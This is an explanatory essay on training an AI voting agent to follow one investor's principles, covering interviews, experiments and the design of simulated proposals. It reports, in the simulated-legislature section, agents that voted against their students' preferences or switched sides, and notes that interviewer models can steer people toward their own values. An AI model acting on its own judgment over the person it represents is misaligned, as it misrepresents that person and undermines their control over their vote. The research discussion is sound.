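# Training an AI agent to vote by one person's principles

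## What it means to train an agent to vote as one person would

A voting agent is a language model that reads a proposal and returns a vote on one person's behalf, usually with a reason. The proposal might be a motion at a company's annual meeting, a ballot measure, or a spending request in an online organisation. Developers build a language model by training a program on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model will give a view on almost any proposal with no further preparation, but a voting agent has the narrower aim of voting as this particular person would have.

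The agent succeeds when it votes as one particular person would, not as the average user or an expert would. Suppose a shareholder would vote against a merger that every analyst and nine in ten of the other shareholders support. An agent that votes for the merger on her behalf has made a mistake, even if the merger makes her money.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) calls this use of a model "representation" and distinguishes it from using models to summarise what the public submits, find statements that many people can accept, or moderate a discussion. A model used for representation predicts what one person would decide about options they have not seen. One project the paper reviews, by Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models on individual voters' preferences, so that the models might later stand in for those voters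 in a collective decision.

### Why people want one

Much of the demand comes from the number of votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which oversees about $4.3 trillion, voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in one year, or roughly ten per meeting (*2025 Investment Stewardship Report*, 2026). At that rate, a private investor with shares in forty companies would face nearly four hundred votes a year, many of them about directors and auditors she has never heard of.

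People who can't keep up with the reading either don't vote or rely on someone else to do it. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body whose members usually vote with digital tokens, members can hand their voting power to a delegate, and a few large delegates can end up deciding most questions. Fund managers buy research and recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. The two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, together hold an estimated 90% of the market (Adams, 2026, *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors*). A voting agent would in principle let someone skip the reading and still have their vote reflect their own judgement.

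The argument from volume is weaker for contested votes than for routine ones, though. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* cites the consultancy Georgeson's counts of 133 environmental and 223 social proposals in 2025, both well down on the year before. The number that came to a vote then fell by a further 47% between the 2025 and 2026 seasons, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). Most of an investor's four hundred votes are on routine business, where her principles hardly matter. Few votes would reveal her principles, which is one reason to write simulated proposals for training instead of waiting for real ones.

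### What exists so far

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving DAO members personal AI agents, or "stewards", that would learn from a member's past actions and vote for them. This description comes from a rival, BeTrueCore, in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. BeTrueCore's developers agree with him that DAOs suffer from low turnout and concentrated power, but they want people to cast every vote themselves, with AI in a read-only role. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that Buterin attributes the weakness of DAOs and democracies to a shortage of attention, and that he calls a future in which "AI becomes the government" dystopian. His stewards are presumably meant to avoid that, since each would answer to one person.

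The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has announced a plan for "digital twins" that would each vote as an individual member would.

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is the only one of the three in use, and it does a different job. Fortune (2026) described it in January as an "AI-driven voting platform" on which the bank's asset managers would rely instead of ISS and Glass Lewis. The Daily Upside quotes a more modest description from the internal memo, that Proxy IQ "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data" from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The Wall Street Journal's account, reproduced in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, adds that the tool gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

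At J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the AI prepares the material and people vote. Under the firm's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), some rules prescribe a vote in advance, but staff can override them if they record why. Staff judge other matters, such as executive pay, case by case. For American companies, the investment professionals use only in-house research to decide. A spokesperson had told Banking Dive that the switch to in-house research would be complete in the first quarter of 2026. The stewardship report says the firm stopped using outside research on American companies on 1 April, except for conflicts of interest and delegations that regulators require.

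### Delegates and trustees

Even if Proxy IQ cast the votes itself, it would have the wrong target for an agent meant to vote as one person would. J.P. Morgan Asset Management votes for what it judges to be in its clients' long-term interest, and it concedes in the stewardship report that "we cannot always reconcile our view with the views of individual clients". The firm also has no single view to reproduce. Its guidelines let portfolio teams vote differently from one another, and in 2025 it recorded split votes on 2,198 proposals.

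In political theory's terms, the firm acts as a trustee, voting for what it thinks serves the person. A delegate votes as the person would. DAO members call anyone who votes with other people's tokens a "delegate", on whatever basis they vote, but the older, stricter meaning is the one that matters for a voting agent. A delegate and a trustee vote differently when the person would vote against their own interest, or against what the trustee takes that interest to be. For example, a shareholder who finds huge salaries distasteful may oppose a pay package that would keep a very good chief executive and raise the value of her shares. Her delegate would then oppose it too, while a trustee might well support it.

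Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the representative as trustee in November 1774, in a speech to the electors of Bristol, who had just sent him to Parliament. He told them that a representative owes his constituents his judgement as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgement to their opinion. The parallel with an agent that serves one person is loose, because Burke was also thinking of the good of the whole nation. But anybody who builds a voting agent has to choose whether it should follow its own judgement or the person's opinion, and researchers have since compared language models in both roles.

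A delegate is the right target for an agent that is meant to follow one person's principles, partly because its votes can be checked. The person can vote on the same proposal herself, and her vote is the correct answer. Checking a trustee requires a theory of what is good for her, and if she does not supply one, the model's developers will have done so unintentionally. However, people vote carelessly, and a faithful delegate would copy the carelessness, so it is sensible to aim for the vote she gives after reading the proposal properly. The two roles are easy to confuse in practice because both produce a vote and a plausible reason. A model trained heavily to give good advice could therefore drift from delegate towards trustee without anybody noticing.

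Lazar and Manuali object to using such an agent for formal democratic decisions. They think some parts of the democratic process have value apart from their results, and that a society shouldn't automate those parts even if the predictions are good. This seems a serious objection to an agent that votes on ballot measures. It has less force for shareholder votes, where most people care mainly about the outcome and many already let a fund manager vote for them.

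### An invented voter

Ruth Calder, an invented example, is a private investor who owns shares in forty companies and votes on shareholder proposals by three principles. She supports making companies disclose facts their shareholders lack. She opposes rules that bind management's business choices, such as what to sell or where to build. She favours limits on the power of any one shareholder, whether a founder, a fund or a family. If a proposal would limit one shareholder's power but also restrict management's business choices, she votes for it.

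Here is how she votes on three short proposals:

1. *The company shall publish each year every political donation it makes, with the recipient and the amount.* Calder votes for. Shareholders have no other way to see where the money goes, and management can still donate as it likes.
2. *The company shall sell no drinks in plastic bottles after 2029.* Against. She may dislike plastic bottles as much as anybody, but packaging is a business choice.
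3. *The company shall issue no new shares to a holder with more than 15% of the votes unless the other holders approve.* For. How to raise money is also a business choice, and Calder would normally leave it to management. This rule stops a large holder from buying its way to control, which counts for more with her.

The donations proposal has real counterparts. Proposals for the disclosure of political spending drew 42% support on average in 2026, according to EconoTimes. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) gives an average of 27.9% for shareholder proposals of all kinds, also using data from Broadridge, which processes shareholder votes. Calder is in a sizeable minority on the donations proposal, and an agent that copied the typical shareholder would often vote differently from her.

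Calder's principles don't settle how to vote on some proposals that combine several demands, which J.P. Morgan Asset Management complains in its stewardship report are increasingly common. Suppose a shareholder motion would require a company to publish its emissions and halve them by 2035. Calder would be inclined to support the disclosure but oppose the binding target. She has ranked limits on power above management's freedom, but she has never ranked disclosure against management's freedom. Unless somebody asks her, the agent will vote by the model default, the stance a model takes when nothing it has been given about the person settles the question.

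### Three ways to put a person into a model

The simplest way to make a model vote like Calder is to write her principles into the prompt, the text the model receives each time it runs. A developer can also include her past votes as examples, either alongside the principles or instead of them. Neither method changes the model itself, so the effect lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

Fine-tuning does alter the model. Every language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights during the original training, and fine-tuning adjusts them through further training, in this case on Calder's votes. Afterwards the model tends to vote as she would even when the prompt contains nothing about her.

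In *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, a post on the forum of Arbitrum, a blockchain network with its own DAO, a developer named Kirill sketched an agent that relies on a prompt alone. The prompt contains a written description of the owner's preferences and ten past proposals with the owner's verdicts. The model first decides whether a new proposal is simple and low-risk enough for it to handle. If so, it chooses a vote, explains the choice to the owner, and submits the vote a day later unless the owner cancels. Kirill also suggested limiting what the agent may decide, for instance to grants below $5,000. When another member doubted that ten examples were enough, he replied that they were examples for the prompt and that training data "would be in the future". Kirill posted the sketch to ask for help and reported no results.

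Calder can read and correct instructions in a prompt, but they contain only what she put into words, which can leave out a lot, as the emissions proposal shows. Past votes carry some of what she didn't say, but the model has to infer the rule behind them. From her vote on the share issue, it might infer that she wants to limit large holders, or merely that she likes proposals about new shares. Fine-tuning can use far more votes than fit comfortably in a prompt, but it has the same ambiguity, and what the model learns is stored in its weights, where she can't read or correct it. Fine-tuning is also more work, so it is worth doing only if the resulting agent beats the in-context baseline, which is the same model without fine-tuning and with her principles or past votes in the prompt.

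A fair comparison requires votes that the agent was not trained on, because an agent that reproduces its training votes perfectly may only have memorised them. The developer therefore fine-tunes the agent on some of Calder's votes, the training set, and holds out others as the test set.

An agent can also score well on held-out votes on ordinary proposals while having learned almost nothing about why the voter votes as she does. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted with management on 90,061 of its 100,672 proposals in 2025, so a program that always sided with management would have matched the firm's votes about 89% of the time without using any of its guidelines.

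For Calder, the work would run in this order:

1. An interviewer, who may be a person or another model, draws out her principles, including the exceptions and the rankings she has never had to state.
2. She votes on simulated proposals, written so that her principles come up often and sometimes collide. Her votes, with any reasons she gives, make up the voting record, and the developer sets some of them aside for testing.
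3. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rest.
4. The agent votes on new proposals and Calder corrects it. Her corrections go into another round of training, and this can happen several times. The agent also needs a rule for handing a vote back to her when it is unsure.
5. The developer tests the agent on the held-out votes, and on pairs of proposals that differ in a single feature, such as whether the holder in the share-issue proposal has 15% of the votes or 1%.

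## Drawing out a person's principles by interview

An interview can turn what Ruth Calder thinks about shareholder votes into a page of text that a model can follow. Most recent experiments use a language model as the interviewer, because it can ask follow-up questions without taking up a human interviewer's time and costs less. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites market data that put the price of an AI-led interview at about a fifth of the price of a human-led one.

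The interviewer starts with an open question, such as what makes Calder vote for or against a proposal. Calder answers with her three principles but does not say what she does when two of them conflict.

The interviewer then turns to hard cases, asking Calder whether she would support a rule requiring the other shareholders' approval before a company buys any business its founder owns. What to buy is a business choice, so her second principle counts against the rule, but her third counts in favour because the rule restrains a founder. Calder would vote for it. When the interviewer asks why, she says that management's freedom is worth little if the founder is the one using it. Her answer reveals a ranking she had never stated. Without it, the agent would have had only the model default to settle the share-issue proposal.

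The model then summarises what it has heard and Calder corrects the summary. Suppose the draft says that she favours small shareholders. She strikes this out, because she has nothing against large holders as such and objects only to their control. If she had let it stand, the agent might have voted for a motion to pay small holders a higher dividend, which she would oppose. The final text might read:

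1. Vote for proposals that make a company disclose facts its shareholders lack.
2. Vote against proposals that bind management's business choices, such as what to sell or where to build.
3. Vote for proposals that limit the power of any one shareholder, whether a founder, a fund or a family. This applies only to holders big enough to sway a vote.
4. If 2 and 3 conflict, follow 3.
5. I have not decided what to do when a proposal joins disclosure to a binding target. Ask me.

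Some developers call a text like this a personal constitution, after the document that sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to hold. Item 5 doesn't determine how the agent votes on any motion, but without it the agent would use the model's default for motions like the one on emissions.

### The Stanford class experiment

The closest thing to a test of this procedure on shareholder votes comes from a 2026 undergraduate class at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew sent thirty students a survey with ten real shareholder proposals and asked for a yes or no on each (*Training AI to Govern for Us*, 2026). They did not tell the students that their votes would later serve as a test.

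In class, each student talked to an agent about how they vote. Software that Fleming built stored the answers in a file and copied the file word for word into the agent's prompt. Each agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, without fine-tuning. The agents then voted on the ten proposals from the survey, and Fleming's program compared their votes with the students' votes.

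On average, the agents matched their students 62% of the time. The teachers call this "hardly impressive", since coin flips would give 50%. Two agents matched on all ten proposals, which the teachers think is very unlikely to be luck. They report no score for Haiku without the interviews or for an agent that always gave the majority's answer, so some of the 12 points above chance may have nothing to do with what the students said.

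Many of the students changed the interview, though Hall had expected them to answer yes or no and leave the rest to Claude. One of the two students with perfect scores began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered. She told it to give her ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student with a perfect score answered only a handful of questions, then asked Claude to interview him about his values and attack his replies. Claude summarised his position from time to time, and he reacted to the summaries.

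A third student answered just five questions, at length. For each he gave a rubric, the evidence the agent should consult, the exceptions, and the cases the rubric did not cover. His rubric for emissions, for example, also covered pollution and deforestation, but not ESG (environmental, social and governance) questions, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. His approach is the nearest of the five to Calder's final text. The teachers describe it as a bet that the agent would do well on anything the rubrics covered and badly on everything else.

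Another student let Claude choose all the questions, stopped after ten, and asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't mentioned. Claude replied that he disliked constraints and wanted transparency. He had never put it that way, but the principle was right. The last of the five skipped the questions and had Claude read the newsletters she follows and write her a constitution from them. That method is the easiest for the person but looks the riskiest, because people also read writers they disagree with.

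The teachers think hard questions and debate are probably a good path, though they want repeated tests. Their results don't establish that these methods work best, because the students chose their own methods and the post describes only one student for each. A student who enjoys defending his views against a model may have clearer and more consistent views than his classmates, and any method would then have produced a good agent for him. The teachers also picked out the two successes after seeing the scores, and they don't say how many lower scorers had tried something similar. To compare the methods, they would have to assign students to them at random and give every student the same amount of time.

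The class showed that these methods are practical in an afternoon. Two students also independently found that Claude's questions clustered on a few subjects, a fault that other interviewers could look for. *An army of citizens building evals* (Hall, 2026) describes later work by the same class but does not report a repeat of the voting test.

### What interviews capture

Researchers had tried interviews led by a model before the class did. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences to GPT-4, then a leading model. Each person covered one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline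 cases for the person to judge. Other groups wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, in one subject, labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new questions on the same subject.

Interviewing beat the self-written paragraph in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three subjects, although the groups were too small to establish this for the bread question, the one most like a vote on principle. Some people also wrote rules they didn't hold. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, presumably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule. Asking about a single borderline case would have revealed the oversight.

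Much longer interviews have since produced conflicting results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on social issues. A model then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. The current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results:

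| What the model had about the person | Share of survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The interviews therefore closed about half the gap between predictions based on demographics and the participants' own consistency. The short self-description, in which people wrote about their background and personality, did not help. However, the interviews and survey answers together did not improve predictions of how the same people played economic games for real money.

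*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found that interviews gave no benefit in predicting hard choices either. In the study, 46 adults did a one-hour typed interview with a model, which asked ten open questions and then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, mostly choices between several reasonable actions. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three points.

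To find the cause, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In a further check, Claude read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions. It found an explicit statement about the relevant kind of situation in only nine of 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma. People had described their values and fears at length but rarely said what they would do when two of their values conflicted. Weaker hints were common but did not predict answers well. Where Claude found some relevant evidence, the option favoured by that evidence matched the person's answer 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer. A second model largely agreed with Claude's labels, but no human checked them.

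Shareholder proposals resemble the questions in both studies. Whether companies should publish their political donations is close to a survey question, and a general interview might well help predict Calder's answer. The share-issue proposal is more like a dilemma, and a long conversation about her childhood and her attitude to money could easily leave out the ranking that decides her vote.

More conversation about general subjects does not seem to solve the problem. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where agents interview users, keep a written memory of their views, and join debates on their behalf. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is identical). In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same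 phrase. Agents with longer memories wrote no more distinctively than the rest. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and a distinctive opinion isn't necessarily an accurate one, but these results are what one would expect if the model falls back on its default views wherever the memory is vague.

It is not enough for the interviewer to adapt to the answers either. Twenty-six of Su and colleagues' participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which gave 39.4% accuracy, compared with 40.2% for the adaptive ones. In a preregistered comparison, Deng and colleagues found that models built from adaptive interviews were no more accurate than models built from fixed questionnaires.

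Whether the questions resemble the votes probably matters more. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a related pattern in a dataset where 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated real answers. People's comments asking for shorter or longer answers predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their stated priorities did not. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that copy the trade-offs in the decisions ahead, with questions about what the person has done in the past instead of their ideals. They haven't shown that this works, and their own fixed questions, which asked about a forced compromise and a broken rule, were partly of this kind but didn't help. Still, the question about the founder's business is much closer to Calder's votes than anything in their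 interview.

Some systems now calculate which question to ask next. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that estimates how much each remaining question would help it predict the answers it needs later, asks the most useful one, and stops when no question would add much. For Calder, such a system should prefer the founder question to a tenth question about disclosure, whose answer it could already guess. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari and Jabarian (2026) apply a similar idea to conversations about investment portfolios and report better recommendations after the first few questions, but only with simulated users, who have definite preferences to report when real users may not.

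### Strength of preference

A week after the voting test, the Stanford teachers put the students' agents into a simulated legislature. The agents voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens to offer other agents for their votes, and could also make public statements. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote whatever the agent wrote afterwards. Students could read their agent's reasoning but not intervene.

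One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, which pleased him. Another voted against every preference its student held and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and she suspected that she hadn't given it enough to defend her position under pressure.

Hall and colleagues conclude that almost none of the agents had the information they needed to bargain. The interviews recorded which way students leaned on an issue, but not how strongly, what they would give up to win, or where they would refuse to compromise. This is plausible, but one uncontrolled run can't establish it. Many agents also paid for votes from agents that already agreed with them, which suggests that Haiku was a poor negotiator regardless of the information it had about its student. Rerunning the legislature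 with strength of preference included in half the prompts would help separate the two explanations.

An agent that only casts votes has to know which principle takes priority when two conflict in the same proposal. Item 4 of Calder's text covers one such conflict. An agent that trades votes must also compare different proposals. The interviewer could ask Calder whether she would accept a ban on plastic bottles at one company in return for ending a founder's extra votes at another. Asking her to rate each issue out of 100 would probably reveal less, because people rate most things highly. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, four of the seven qualities had average ratings above 80.

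### Finding a view or creating one

A more basic objection is that the interview may create the views it records. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people often construct a preference when asked for it. An article summarised in The Living Library, an online collection on governance, makes a similar point about using AI to draw out political preferences, which it says depend on the setting in which people decide. If Calder had never thought about founders selling businesses to their own companies, the interviewer's choice of example could have produced her ranking.

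A model may also steer the person it interviews. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that models asked about politics sometimes bring in values that differ from the user's. In Hall's class, Claude sometimes proposed a principle that felt right once the student saw it, but at other times students felt they were "letting Claude do the thinking for us". An agent that supplies a view when the person has none yet is acting on its own judgment, as Burke's trustee does.

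There is some evidence against a large effect. Li and colleagues found that people whom GPT-4 had interviewed answered the test questions in much the same way as people who had written their own paragraph. But those interviews lasted only five minutes, and comparing groups would miss individuals whom the model had pushed in opposite directions. The Stanford students had voted before they met their agents, so if the interview had changed a student's mind, the agent should have done worse on those earlier votes. The hard questions and the debate don't seem to have changed the views of the two students whose agents had perfect scores. Some of the other agents' errors could reflect students changing their minds.

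Calder can also check a proposed principle against votes she cast before the interview. Suppose that three years ago she voted for a motion to stop a retailer renting its shops from its largest shareholder. Where to rent is a business choice, so her second principle alone would have led her to vote against the motion. The new ranking gives the vote she actually cast, and the interviewer cannot have influenced that vote because the interview came long afterward.

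A mismatch would be harder to interpret. The principle might be wrong or lack an exception, or Calder might have voted carelessly or changed her mind since. Low and colleagues found that HABERMOLT could not distinguish a user who was correcting the agent from one whose opinion had changed, and they suggest asking the user. The interviewer should apply the principle to the old votes and show Calder only the mismatches. Chen and colleagues note that people can explain choices they never made, so if the interviewer asked her to explain each vote, she could probably find a reason that fitted.

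*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction, using debate to derive written principles from recorded preferences. This avoids leading questions, but a choice alone doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it, and a principle with enough exceptions can fit any short list of votes. Votes used to derive the principles also can't be held out to test them.

The check also works only if the person does it. Only 8 of the 91 HABERMOLT users whose agents had submitted opinions ever revised one, so an interviewer would do better to go through the mismatches with Calder before the interview ends than to send her the text to read on her own. Since she has cast few contested votes, most of her principles would go unchecked until she votes on simulated proposals.

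## Building a voting record from simulated proposals

An agent could learn about Ruth Calder's principles from only a few of her real votes, because most are on routine business. Her record would probably be lopsided too, so an agent trained on it could do well by always siding with management, as it could with J.P. Morgan Asset Management's record.

Picking examples by hand may not solve the problem. Kirill asked for "strong" examples of past votes for his prompt, but the votes that come to mind as strong are probably the easy ones, which show little about how someone ranks two principles.

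Features of real proposals also occur together, and collecting more votes doesn't separate them. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a four-run chemical experiment with the same problem. Both runs at 250 degrees use 1.0% catalyst, and both runs at 200 degrees use 1.5%. If the yield changes, nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed it. Statisticians call such effects confounded. *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, from the handbook of the American standards institute NIST, calls a design that confounds single features with each other "pretty useless for any purpose whatsoever".

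Suppose Calder's contested votes looked like this:

| Proposal | Discloses information | Politically charged | Calder's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all political donations | Yes | Yes | For |
| Publish all spending on lobbying | Yes | Yes | For |
| Open a second warehouse | No | No | Against |
| Sell the furniture division | No | No | Against |

Calder is voting for disclosure and against interference in business choices. A rule of supporting anything politically charged fits all four votes just as well, and would still fit four hundred votes of the same kinds. The two rules lead to different votes only on other kinds of proposals. Calder would support a motion to publish the auditor's fees, which requires disclosure but isn't politically charged, and oppose a ban on political donations, which is politically charged but restricts business choices. An agent that had learned the political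 rule would get both votes wrong.

Adding the ban to the record would solve only part of the problem. As long as every disclosure proposal is about a charged subject, a developer can't tell from the votes whether Calder supports disclosure on dull ones. A developer who writes simulated proposals can include the one about the auditor's fees.

### Earlier models of a single judge

Psychologists were fitting formulas to one person's judgements decades before language models existed. In their method, policy capturing, one judge gives verdicts on many cases, each described by the same list of numerical cues. A linear regression then finds the cue weights, called the judge's "policy", that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the verdicts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace about "what is on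 the corn judge's mind".

A policy for Calder might give a proposal +2 if it discloses information, −2 if it binds management and +5 if it limits a large holder. A positive total means a vote for the proposal, and a negative total means a vote against it. The share-issue proposal scores 5 − 2 = +3, so she supports it. The motion to publish emissions and halve them scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the policy leaves the vote open, as her written principles do.

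Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula like this could do a judge's job better than the judge. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The typical formula reached .31, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a seventh of the patients and compared both on the rest, 79% of the formulas were still more accurate.

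A copy can beat the original because it never gets tired or distracted. Goldberg adapts an equation that shows what the formula gains and loses:

Formula's correlation with the diagnoses = *G* × *Rₑ*

Psychologist's correlation = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

*Rₑ* measures how well the best possible weights predict the diagnoses. *G* measures how closely the psychologist's formula resembles that best formula, and *Rₛ* measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings. *C* stands for any real skill that the formula misses. *G* averaged .68 and *Rₑ* averaged .46, so the formula scored their product, .31. Multiplying that by an *Rₛ* of .77 reduced the psychologist's first term to .24, and the extra skill, with *C* at .08, added back only about .05.

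Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave a better result (.35) than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse (.33) than the average, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

Goldberg's psychologists were trying to guess a diagnosis, whereas a voting agent is trying to match Calder's considered vote. That vote has no separate correct answer, so the agent can't improve on it. The relevant figure from Goldberg's study is therefore the .77 correlation between the formulas and the psychologists' own ratings. Removing random error is still useful. If Calder misreads a disclosure motion late at night and votes against it, an agent that follows her usual rule will vote for it, and she would probably agree with the agent in the morning.

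Dawes calls the replacement of a judge by a formula fitted to that judge "bootstrapping". He and a colleague, Corrigan, also found a reason to doubt that the formulas had captured anything personal. They kept the direction of each cue but replaced the judges' weights with random ones, and then with equal ones. Dawes reports these correlations with the true outcomes:

| Outcome | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
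|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses, by a hidden rule | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Rough weights are good enough for predicting outcomes, but not for imitating a particular person. Dawes notes that if two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first cue double correlates .80 with a score that counts the second double. Suppose two voters both like disclosure and leaving management free, but one gives double weight to disclosure and the other to management's freedom. Their scores would be very similar, but they would disagree on every proposal that calls for disclosure and binds management, and on every proposal that does neither.

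A developer also can't conclude from a high score that the agent has learned the right kind of rule. The hidden rule for the ellipses multiplied their features together, yet a formula that only added them scored .97.

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 cancer patients. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the details the doctors had recorded did. This suggests using Calder's interview to list the features and her votes to estimate their weights.

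### Designing the proposals

Three features of a proposal come from Calder's written principles: whether it discloses information, whether it binds management, and whether it limits a large holder. The developer should add features that shouldn't matter to her but could mislead the agent, such as whether the topic is politically charged and whether the board opposes the proposal. Other features that might matter, like the company's name or the length of the text, can vary at random.

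Five yes-or-no features combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If the developer writes one proposal for each combination, each feature is present in 16 proposals and absent from 16, and the two groups are balanced on the other four features. The difference between Calder's votes in the two groups is the effect of that feature.

Half of the 32 proposals can provide much of the same information. One way to choose them is to keep those with an odd number of yeses: five with one yes, ten with three, and one with five. Each row below stands for two of these 16 proposals.

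| Discloses information | Binds management | Limits a large holder | Politically charged or opposed by the board | Calder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | One charged, one opposed | No principle applies |
| Yes | No | No | One neither, one both | For |
| No | Yes | No | One neither, one both | Against |
| No | No | Yes | One neither, one both | For |
| Yes | Yes | No | One charged, one opposed | Undecided |
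| Yes | No | Yes | One charged, one opposed | For |
| No | Yes | Yes | One charged, one opposed | For |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | One neither, one both | For |

Every row contains one charged proposal and one uncharged one, so Calder's ten clear votes in favour are split evenly between the two kinds and give no evidence that she cares about politics.

Two features have a joint effect, or interaction, when one changes how much the other matters. For example, a proposal that binds management normally loses Calder's vote, but not if it also restrains a founder. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of lecture notes, shows that the half-design cannot separate the effect of a single feature from the joint effect of the other four, or the joint effect of a pair from that of the other three. If joint effects of three or more features are negligible, the 16 votes are enough to separate the effects of all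 five features and all ten pairs. NIST calls this property resolution V, and lists designs that have it with 64 cases for eight features and 128 for ten.

Calder's votes break the assumption. Suppose she votes against the four proposals in the table where her principles give no answer. She then votes for six of the eight proposals that are either both politically charged and opposed by the board or neither, but for only four of the eight that are just one of the two. An analyst would conclude that she responds to the combination of politics and board opposition, when she ignores both. The pattern appears because her three principles interact. Once a limit on a large holder has settled the vote, disclosure and management's freedom can't change it. The false pattern disappears in the full set of 32 proposals, so that set is safer for a person whose principles override one another.

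The choice of half matters too. The lecture notes describe an experiment on springs, also with five features and 16 runs, whose design confounds some pairs of features with other pairs. If that design were used with Calder's features in the order of the table, the joint effect of binding management and limiting a holder, which is where her ranking shows, would be inseparable from the joint effect of politics and board opposition.

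People vote inconsistently, so even 32 votes is a small sample. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For five features that means 75 to 100 votes, or about three proposals for each of the 32 combinations, with the proposals covering different companies and subjects. Reliably estimating the effects of pairs of features would take more votes.

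A language model can draft the proposals from the list of features, but someone who hasn't seen the list should read each draft and mark which features it has. For example, the list may describe a motion to "publish a plan for closing the coal plants" as requiring only disclosure, while most readers would think it also commits the company to closing them.

Some combinations will look absurd, such as a board recommending that the founder who controls it lose his extra votes. A few proposals like that could stop Calder from taking the exercise seriously. Changing the circumstances, for instance by giving the company an independent board, is usually better than deleting the proposal. Deleting it upsets the balance, and if every implausible case has the same two features, deleting them all can confound those features again.

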